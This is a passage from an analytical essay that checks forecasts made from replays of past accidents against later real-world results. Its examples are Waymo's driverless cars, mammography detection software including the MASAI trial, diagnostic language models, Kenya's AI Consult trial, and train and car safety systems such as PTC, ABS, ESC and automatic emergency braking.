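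The kind of crash that would remain was also easy to predict in 2020. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* reported that in Waymo's earlier test driving around Phoenix, 14 of the 18 actual contacts involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind.

Jang's analysis provides a further check that needs no mileage data, because it compares the share of crashes belonging to each type. Left turns across another vehicle's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and single-vehicle crashes were similarly rare. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. Jang classified the crash reports with a language model, which made errors, but correcting for them would strengthen the single-vehicle result. The left-turn result is less certain because the federal data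 offer no direct way to check the model's coding of left turns.

Head-on crashes fit this pattern less well. The software avoided all three in the replay, but on the road Waymos had nine in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 in the benchmark, a difference that is not statistically significant. Even a car that obeys every rule may have no room to avoid a vehicle that crosses into its lane.

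Overall, the results bear out Waymo's replay as a forecast for its own service. The company tested working software on detailed reconstructions from a place where it operated, and treated the results as one piece of evidence among several. It then measured crashes per mile on the road. Those measurements include crashes that a human driver would have prevented and crashes caused by false alarms or new failures, as long as the Waymo made contact with something. The replay could not have shown that such crashes would be rare enough to leave a large net benefit.

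Driverless cars have also been in accidents that no one would have predicted from records of fatal crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out as it braked. The car ran over the teenager's foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A human driver would probably have moved the car much sooner.

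The software has changed a great deal since 2021, so the road data do not confirm the results for the exact system that the researchers simulated. The company's forecast was still roughly right after five years of changes, but a worse update could have made it wrong even if the original study contained no errors.

### Other companies, other roads and earlier claims

Waymo's results provide little evidence about how safe its competitors are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and found that Cruise had more crashes per mile than Waymo. Both companies were driving in the same city, but the comparison covered only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Most other companies publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous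 vehicles' blind spot* (2026) found no common standard for comparing companies' claims because their reporting is inconsistent.

A more extreme example is Autoware, an open-source driving system. Like Waymo's system, it is designed to drive without human supervision in certain conditions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested it in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It demonstrated only 6 of the 14 driving competencies they assessed. Although it never drinks or looks at a phone, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

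Waymo's 95% reduction does not confirm the claim in the 2016 speech that automation might prevent 19 of every 20 crashes. The similar numbers are a coincidence. The speech referred to crashes of every severity across the country, whereas the 95% is for serious-injury crashes involving one company's cars on selected streets. For all police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 68%. A forecast based on the 94% of crashes attributed to drivers would also have been the same for Autoware as for Waymo.

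The results may not carry over to different roads, even for Waymo. Scanlon and colleagues found that Chandler had a larger share of fatal crashes involving crossing traffic than the rest of the Phoenix area, which had fewer single-vehicle crashes than the rest of the country. Every crash in the replay with a recorded road surface happened on a dry road. Waymo's published comparison covers five urban areas with no appreciable snowfall. A replay of crashes on icy rural roads would be a useful start for a company planning to operate there, but only miles driven on such roads could confirm the replay's results.

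### What the data show about deaths

Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its published count includes three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. At the national rate, human driving over the same distance would result in about three deaths. Even if none of the three crashes was fatal, Waymo's mileage would be just short of the 275 million miles required by Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

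The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo also says it designed its system to avoid speeding, impairment and distraction, which are among the leading causes of fatal crashes. But deaths could fall by a different percentage than serious injuries. For example, a drunk driver who hits a stopped Waymo from behind at 90 mph might kill someone no matter how well the software drives.

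The Chandler replay is the most direct evidence on deaths so far, because the researchers selected fatal crashes. But it included no roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and Waymo's measured crash rates exclude freeways, so neither can show whether Waymo's cars would prevent deaths at freeway speeds.

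## Clinical AI: from missed diagnoses to trials

Waymo's replay of fatal crashes predicted fairly well how its cars later performed on the road. About twenty years earlier, radiologists had run the same kind of test on software that looks for breast cancer, but that forecast was wrong. Newer software for the same job then did well in a large randomised trial, although its replay scores had been no better.

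### 115 missed cancers

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks possible cancers on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998.

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) describes an early test of how much detection software might help. Researchers at 13 facilities collected the mammograms on which screening had found 1,083 cancers. For 427 of those cancers, they also had the woman's previous mammogram, which had not led to a diagnosis. The cancer was visible in retrospect on 286 of these earlier mammograms. Panels of radiologists reviewed the 286 blind and judged 115 suspicious enough to justify a recall. The researchers counted these 115 as missed cancers, and the software marked 89 of them (77%).

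If the 427 cancers are counted as caught and the 115 as missed, the original radiologists had a sensitivity of 79%. Acting on all 89 correct marks would have raised it to 95%.

This replay was more careful than Datadog's test of Codex. The blind review reduced hindsight bias, and the researchers also checked for false alarms by measuring how often 14 radiologists recalled women before and after their clinics installed CAD. The recall rate was 8.3% before and 7.6% after. Burhenne concluded that CAD could have reduced the misses by 77% without increasing recalls.

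But the 77% and the steady recall rate came from different mammograms. Nobody had observed how the 14 radiologists responded to marks on the missed cancers. Their recall rate would also have stayed the same if they were dismissing almost every mark, including correct ones.

The selection of cases also favoured the software, as it did in Datadog's test. Every woman in the replay turned out to have cancer, compared with about five in every 1,000 women screened. The researchers defined a miss as a cancer that the original radiologists had overlooked but fresh radiologists had picked out. All 115 cases met that definition, so a second human reader might have caught many of them without any software.

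Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, included women without cancer. They mixed 31 mammograms from women whose cancers surfaced within two years with 89 normal ones, and 19 radiologists read the set first without CAD and then with it. The software marked 16 of the 31 cancers, but it also marked 73 of the 89 normal mammograms. With CAD, the radiologists spotted the cancer in 42% of their readings of the 31 cancer cases, up from 32%, but they also wanted to recall 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%.

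Another replay shows how often reviewers can find something suspicious when they look back. In *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that other radiologists had read as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before a cancer diagnosis. They recommended further tests in 313 cases (83%), whereas American radiologists normally recall about 10% of women. The area that worried them precisely matched the cancer in only 177 of the 313 cases, and the study counted those 177 as missed cancers.

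Publicity for such studies tended to ignore the difference between software marking a cancer and a specialist finding it. *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*, a 2004 press release from the radiology society RSNA, reported that CAD had marked 71% of missed cancers on mammograms taken at least a year before diagnosis. According to the text, specialists using CAD "had the potential" to identify those cancers, but the headline presents the increase as having already happened.

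### What happened in clinics

CAD spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payments for it in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008 they used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and it cost the country more than $400 million a year.

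Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three states adopted CAD, which made it possible to compare their results before and after.

| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| All cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers found | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Ductal carcinomas in situ found | 1.17 | 1.57 |

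Ductal carcinoma in situ is an early growth that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The increases in recalls and biopsies were statistically significant, but none of the changes in cancers found were. The rise in sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0% could also have been chance, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. By one estimate from these data, clinics using CAD recalled 157 extra women and performed 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. The steady recall rate of the 14 radiologists in 2000 had not predicted the increase in recalls.

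Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way, and their false-alarm rates were almost identical. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with CAD did not explain them. CAD was not randomly assigned to clinics, and those that bought it might have differed in other ways, but such differences would probably not have hidden a rise in sensitivity from 79% to 95%.

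Robert Nishikawa, an imaging researcher then at the University of Chicago, thought many studies had measured CAD's benefit wrongly. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, he argued that researchers need to know how many cancers radiologists miss, since CAD can only affect those, and that the best anyone could hope for was to find cancers at an earlier stage. This is a reasonable objection to counting cancers. If CAD helps a radiologist find a cancer one screening round early, that cancer isn't counted in the next round, so the yearly total may hardly change even though the woman benefits. But cancers found earlier should be smaller. Radiology Today describes a 2011 study of 1.6 million mammograms that tested this and found no improvement in the size or stage of invasive cancers, or in whether they had reached the lymph nodes.

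### Why correct marks did so little

*Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) provides much of the explanation. Eight radiologists read 300 old mammograms, including 66 with cancers that the original radiologists had missed. With CAD, sensitivity rose by 9.9% and recalls by 12.1%. On average, the eight radiologists ignored 71% of the software's correct marks.

If radiologists had acted on 29% of the correct marks in the replay from 2000, the 89 marked cancers would have yielded about 26 extra detections. Sensitivity would then have risen from 79% to about 84%, not 95%. Sensitivity at the seven facilities rose by about the same amount, though the close match is partly luck.

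Radiologists were sensible to ignore most marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on the most optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find one additional cancer. More than a fifth of the mammograms in Nishikawa's experiment contained a missed cancer, so the radiologists had better reason to take marks seriously than they would in a clinic.

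Some radiologists may also have relied on the software too much. Among the 107 radiologists in Lehman's study who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. But they cite earlier research in which radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible cancer if the software had not marked it, an effect that running the software on past missed cancers can't reveal.

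### Cancers that surface between screenings

Today's systems learn from large collections of mammograms, and researchers have tested many of them on interval cancers, which women discover after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran the AI system Transpara on the last screening mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of all screening mammograms receive each score. A third of the 429 scored 10. Two radiologists, who knew that every woman had cancer, judged that 169 of the cancers were at least faintly visible. In 83 cases, the cancer was visible, the score was 10 and the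 software had marked the right place. On that basis, the researchers estimated that AI could prevent up to 19% of interval cancers.

They did not suggest recalling every woman who scored 10. That would have meant recalling about 10% of those screened, while Swedish clinics recalled about 3%. So they counted only visible, correctly marked cancers, which a radiologist might have recognised with the software's help. The estimate fell to 11% with a stricter cutoff that about 4% of screened women would exceed, and to 5% with one that about 1% would exceed. They also cited Nishikawa's finding that radiologists often ignore correct marks.

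Other replays show how much the result depends on what counts as a success. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 Norwegian interval cancers with the highest risk score. The software had marked the right place in 93 (78%). But only 25 (21%) were both correctly marked and, in radiologists' judgment, visible enough that someone might have acted on them. If a radiologist who knows where the cancer is still sees too little to justify a recall, one who doesn't know will probably dismiss the mark.

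Software can also correctly flag a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong spot on her mammogram. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers on three-dimensional mammograms. AI located 16 correctly and marked the wrong spot in 11 others.

Many interval cancers show no visible signs on the screening mammogram. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 119 cases from a Swiss programme, and radiologists found signs of cancer in only 31%. For the rest, better reading of the same image may not help, but another kind of scan might. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial in which AI identified women at high risk despite a normal mammogram. Among these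 women, those who had an MRI had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who did not. That figure measures the effect of MRI on the women the AI selected, not the AI's effect on everyone screened.

### The MASAI trial

The most important test so far is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden, which also used Transpara. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious spots, as Lund University explains. A single radiologist read about 90% of the mammograms in this second group.

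Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the results for interval cancers in January 2026. The table adds the number of cancers found at screening, from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the recall rates for the first 80,033 women, from *Augmentation or erosion?*

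| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 only) | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Radiologists with AI found more cancers with no more false alarms, and they did 44% less reading.

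The effect on interval cancers is less certain. ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The estimate was 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was at most 20% worse than two radiologists, and AI met that standard. The trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, although there were also fewer invasive ones with AI (75 compared with 89).

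The rise in sensitivity came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. With the same fall in interval cancers but no extra cancers found at screening, sensitivity would have been only about 76%. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up cannot separate these groups, and nobody yet knows whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths. AuntMinnie quotes an estimate that it would take 10 to 20 years to find out.

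The forecast by Lång and colleagues fits the trial reasonably well. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on the cutoff, and the trial's was 12%. But the trial's confidence interval is so wide that a forecast of zero would also have fitted. Lång and colleagues also assumed in their replay that AI would be added to existing screening, whereas in the trial it replaced the second radiologist for most women.

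A larger trial would make any effect of AI easier to detect. In November 2026 England began a trial of AI-aided screening with nearly 700,000 women, according to *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA. At the Swedish rate, 350,000 women, about half that number, would have about 616 interval cancers without AI, and about 542 if AI prevents 12% of them. If AI made no difference, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

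### Why the newer software did better

Someone comparing the two generations of software by their replay scores might have chosen the wrong one. The old software marked 77% of the 115 missed cancers, while Transpara gave a top score to, and correctly marked, 83 of the 169 visible interval cancers (49%). These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 169 included very faint cancers and the 115 did not, but they gave no reason to expect that Transpara would succeed where the old software had failed.

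The old software and Transpara produced very different false alarms. The old software marked 82% of the normal mammograms in the study by Ciatto and colleagues, so radiologists could learn almost nothing from a mark. With Transpara, about 44 in every 1,000 women with a top score have cancer, according to Lång and colleagues. That is about one in 23, which is still a small chance but enough to justify a careful second look.

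Clinics also used the software differently. CAD could help only if a radiologist looked at a mark and changed their mind. In MASAI, the score also determined which mammograms got a second radiologist, and that worked whether or not anyone trusted the marks. The other 90% had only one reader, so the trial could have missed some cancers, since a second radiologist sometimes catches what the first overlooks. The trial counted any such misses, because they would show up later as interval cancers.

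The trial's radiologists also worked in a different system. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram and recall about five times as many women as Swedish clinics do, so MASAI doesn't show what Transpara would do in an American clinic. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which single radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly. The paper advises against averaging the trials' results, because they addressed different questions.

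Results from routine use are encouraging too. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists in a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with about the same number of recalls. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, and false positives fell by about a third. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than MASAI, but the early clinical data on CAD were not randomised either and looked much worse.

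The timing of the evidence also matters. Medicare began paying more for CAD before anyone had done a large comparison of results in ordinary clinics. Most American clinics were already using CAD by the time Lehman and colleagues published one, whereas Sweden ran a randomised trial first.

### Language models and old cases

Researchers have also run language models on the records of past patients. In an early example, *Use of GPT-4 to Analyze Medical Records of Patients With Extensive Investigations* (Shea, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the histories of patients in Hong Kong whose diagnoses had come late. As with the 115 missed cancers, the patients were in the sample because doctors had failed to diagnose them promptly, so the comparison with doctors could only favor the software.

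Later studies used a more ordinary mix of patients. *Performance evaluation of large language models* tested five models on 154 emergency patients at a Chinese hospital in 2025. The best, DeepSeek-V3, got the main diagnosis right in 90% of cases, compared with 77.5% for junior emergency doctors. *ChatGPT With GPT-4 Outperforms Emergency Department Physicians in Diagnostic Accuracy* had earlier found that GPT-4 was more accurate than resident doctors, judged against the discharge diagnosis. These samples include patients whom the doctors diagnosed correctly, so they can reveal mistakes that the model makes and doctors don't. But the studies test the model against doctors, whereas a hospital that buys a model will usually have its doctors use it.

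A patient's file also contains the results of other people's thinking. If a doctor suspected a blood clot in the lung and ordered a scan, the scan is in the file, and a model that reads it gets credit for a diagnosis the doctor had already partly made. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, describes a test of 21 language models on simulated cases. Given all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. The models did poorly at the earlier stage of listing what might be wrong, when a doctor has to decide what to test for, and a replay that starts from the completed file skips that stage.

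Progress since then has been fast, and the models in most of these studies are now old. M3 Global Research describes a 2026 study that tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, on material that included the charts of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. Across the study's reasoning tasks, the model named the correct diagnosis or a close one about 80% of the time, which was better than the doctors. Newer models would probably score higher, but scores on old files don't measure what doctors will do with the answers.

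Malpractice cases are a limited source of evidence about past errors. *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* tested three language models on nine fictional cases in which a hospital or doctor might be liable, such as a missed bleed in the brain and an allergic reaction to an antibiotic. One of the three expert judges had written the cases, yet the judges could not agree on one of the nine until they consulted a professor of emergency medicine. Real claims would also introduce selection bias, because they come only from patients who were hurt and decided to complain.

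### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

In Kenya, researchers went on to test a language model with real patients. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the notes clinicians type during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own.

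Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Devex, a news site about international development, reported that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. This was already better evidence than a replay, because clinicians were using the tool with live patients and could ignore its advice.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 without it, and followed the officers' patients for 14 days to see whether treatment failed.

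Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits preferred the notes of officers with AI. The odds of being judged appropriate were 74% higher for these officers' recorded diagnoses and 71% higher for their treatment plans. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI.

After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the raw result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If officers with AI saw more of their patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw percentages would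 make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted result amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could be anything from 13 fewer to one more.

One reason for the weak effect on patients, also seen in mammography, is that clinicians often didn't fully follow the tool's advice. In a review of 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, experts rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases.

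Another reason is that nearly all the patients got better anyway. If a quarter of the 94 failures in the group without AI resulted from a wrong diagnosis, and the tool would have prevented 16% of those, there would have been about four fewer failures, far too few for the trial to detect. Most errors in primary care probably do no lasting harm, because illnesses such as colds go away even if they are misdiagnosed. Better notes can also exaggerate the tool's benefit, if officers without AI gave the right treatment but recorded it poorly.

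The tool may still be useful despite these results. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so there may have been less to improve than elsewhere, and GPT-4o is far behind current models. The tool cost about four cents per patient to run, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

AI Consult may also have benefits that the trial was unlikely to detect. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. She may well be right, and the baby may need surgery. But a heart defect can take much longer than 14 days to cause visible harm, and few children have one. Simulations based on the trial's first results suggested that researchers would need more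 than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital stays.

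## How forecasts from past accidents turned out for earlier safety technology

The forecast for computer-aided mammography failed, while Waymo's held up. Older safety technology in trains, cars and aircraft provides more forecasts to check. Most of it involves little or no AI, but people often argued for it in the same way, by counting past accidents it might have prevented, and we can now compare those counts with years of results.

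### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) automatically brakes a train that is about to exceed a speed limit, enter a work zone, pass through a switch left in the wrong position or hit another train. For decades, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) kept a list of accidents that PTC could have prevented. The first was a 1969 collision between two commuter trains in Darien, Connecticut, that killed four people (NTSB, 2019). Over the next 50 years, the NTSB investigated more than 150 such accidents, which killed almost 300 people.

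The list is more believable than most such counterfactuals because PTC applies the brakes without relying on anyone to heed a warning. But Mercatus Center's *Positive Train Control*, a critique of the government's analysis, objects that the estimated benefits appear to come from past accidents that "someone judged could have been prevented" rather than from studies of PTC in use.

The more serious problem was the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* cites an official estimate of about $14 billion for full installation. The accidents on the list had caused 298 deaths, 6,763 injuries and nearly $385 million in property damage by late 2017, according to the Associated Press's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*. At that rate, 20 years of accidents would cause about 124 deaths, 2,800 injuries and $160 million in damage. If preventing a death is worth $10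 million and an injury $200,000, avoiding all these accidents would be worth about $2 billion, a seventh of the cost.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had also said repeatedly that it could not justify an immediate mandate for positive train control on direct safety benefits. Congress imposed one anyway in 2008, after a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. *Positive Train Control*, from the US Government Accountability Office, later reported that the FRA had found the costs to outweigh the safety benefits, though railroads might gain in other ways. An accurate list of accidents that a technology could prevent may therefore not be enough to justify buying it.

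Railroads had positive train control (PTC) running on all the required track by the end of 2020. Its effect since then is hard to isolate because they installed it gradually and the accidents it targets were already rare. Railroads count how often PTC intervenes as intended, but not every intervention prevents an accident, since some drivers would have braked a moment later anyway.

Two Amtrak accidents since 2020 were of kinds that PTC is not designed to prevent. In 2021, a train derailed on poor track near Joplin, Montana, killing three people, and in 2022, another hit a lorry at a crossing near Mendon, Missouri, killing four. The Congressional Research Service notes that the vast majority of rail deaths involve crossings or trespassers, which PTC does not address.

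PTC does not stop every collision between trains either. In March 2024, a Norfolk Southern freight train ran into the back of a stationary one in Pennsylvania while PTC was working. The rules allowed the driver to proceed slowly if the train could stop short of any obstruction. PTC enforced the speed limit, but the driver was still responsible for stopping.

### Anti-lock brakes

Braking too hard can lock a car's wheels, and the driver cannot steer while the front wheels are locked. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) prevent this by releasing and reapplying the brakes many times a second. In 1986, the German researcher Langwieder forecast from past crashes that fitting ABS to every car in Germany would cut crashes involving injury or heavy damage by 10–15%.

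Track tests were just as encouraging. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes 494 straight-line stops with four-wheel ABS on surfaces from dry concrete to gravel. The vehicles never swung sideways in these stops, but with ABS switched off, they did in 72 of 88 stops on one slippery surface.

Results on the road were very different. In American data from 1989 to 1993, cars with ABS had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads and 27% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, trains or animals. But they had 28% more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road, and the overall effect on fatal crashes was close to zero.

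The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes shrank over time, but Kahane and Dang still found 9% more of them among cars with ABS in data from 1995 to 2007. They found 1% fewer fatal crashes overall (90% confidence interval from 4% fewer to 2% more). ABS reduced crashes of all severities combined by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans, and reduced injury crashes by about as much. The German forecast was thus roughly twice the later American result for injuries, and ABS did not clearly reduce deaths. The comparison is rough because the two countries differ.

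Langwieder's data on cars without ABS could not have revealed the extra run-off-road crashes, and nobody has convincingly explained them since. Drivers may have taken more risks. In Munich in the early 1980s, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups had the same overall crash rate but different types of crashes. The crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented, so it probably still reduced harm. The Munich researchers thought drivers had offset some of the benefit, for instance by paying less attention because they felt safer.

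In an American experiment, NHTSA lent people instrumented cars for two months, one month with ABS and one without, and found no significant difference in how they drove. But a month may be too short for habits to change, and the Munich crash data covered three years.

Another possibility is that drivers did not know how to use ABS. Many had learned to pump the brake pedal, which can keep the system from working, and the system's noise and vibration might have startled others into releasing the pedal. Alcohol may have made this worse. Kahane and Dang cite a study of fatal crashes from 1993 to 1995 in which drinking drivers of cars with ABS had 64% more crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. By 1996–1998, drinking drivers no longer had more crashes than expected, perhaps because they had learned how the brakes worked.

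Broughton and Baughan (2000), in *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, analysed nearly 21,000 questionnaires from British car owners. Drivers with ABS reported about 10% fewer accidents, but after adjustment for differences in drivers, cars and mileage, the gap was only 3% and could easily have been due to chance. Among drivers with ABS, those who knew more about it had fewer accidents. But older men with ABS reported more accidents than similar drivers without it, even if they knew a lot about it, so ignorance cannot fully explain why the survey found so little benefit.

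The test-track drivers were experts who knew they were about to brake hard. In an emergency, an ordinary driver has to press the pedal firmly, keep pressing and steer gently. ABS lets drivers steer during hard braking, so a driver who panics can also steer off the road. Kahane and Dang list this among several hypotheses, but research did not confirm any of them as the main cause.

### Electronic stability control

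Electronic stability control (ESC) compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to skid, ESC brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring it back on course. It uses much of the same hardware as ABS, but it can act before the driver brakes or notices the danger.

Regulators required ESC only after researchers had measured its effect on real crashes. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1997, and by 2004 enough cars had it for researchers to compare crash rates. They found large reductions in fatal single-vehicle crashes. Congress told NHTSA to act in 2005, and in 2007 the agency required ESC on all new cars and light trucks by September 2011. ABS was nearly required before its effect on real crashes was known. In 1991, when the track results looked outstanding, Congress ordered NHTSA to consider new braking standards, including ABS. The agency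 shelved the idea in 1996 after seeing the crash data.

An early NHTSA evaluation found that electronic stability control (ESC) cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% for cars and 70% for light trucks. A later NHTSA evaluation, from 2011, found that ESC cut fatal crashes of all kinds by 23% for cars and 20% for light trucks. It cut fatal crashes that began with a rollover by 56% for cars and 74% for light trucks.

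Even measured results can change as data accumulate. The early evaluation put the reduction in all fatal crashes at 14% for cars and 28% for light trucks, whereas the later one found a larger reduction for cars than for light trucks. But both found a substantial benefit, unlike the early studies of ABS. ESC also more than offset the harm ABS seemed to do. If ABS raises a car's rate of fatal run-off-road crashes by 9% and ESC then lowers it by 36%, the combined effect is a 30% reduction (1 − 1.09 × 0.64).

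### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects a vehicle ahead and brakes if a collision is imminent. Before it was common, researchers used American crash records to count the crashes for which such a system would have been relevant. One count was 2.3 million a year for forward collision systems, which warn the driver or brake, and another was 1.2 million. These estimates of the technology's potential differed by nearly a factor of two, even before accounting for how well it worked.

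The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which includes NHTSA and most large carmakers in the US market, has since measured the effect of automatic emergency braking (AEB). It combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Mileage was not available, so it used crashes that AEB should not affect as a proxy for exposure. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often. The reduction was 46% for the oldest models and 52% for the newest. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a 55% reduction in such crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

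Neither study had data on whether drivers had switched the system off, so AEB may do slightly better than this when it is on. Still, anyone who assumed that AEB would prevent all the relevant crashes would have expected about twice the benefit. If AEB halves the relevant crashes, equipping every vehicle with it would prevent about 600,000 crashes a year by the lower count and 1.1 million by the higher one.

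German insurance data suggest a similar effect. UDV's *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), from the German insurers' accident research body, compares 160 accidents in which every car had AEB with 2,562 in which none did. Collisions with a vehicle moving or waiting ahead made up 12.5% of the accidents with AEB and about 25% of those without. That is one such collision for every seven other accidents with AEB, and about one for every three without. If AEB has no effect on other accidents, it reduced these collisions by about 57%. The AEB group included only 20 of them, so the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%.

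The same methods give much weaker results for other driver aids. AEB that detects pedestrians and cyclists reduced frontal crashes with them by only 9% in the PARTS data. One likely reason is that the crashes counted as relevant include some that no braking system could prevent, such as when a person steps out from behind a parked car too late for the car to stop.

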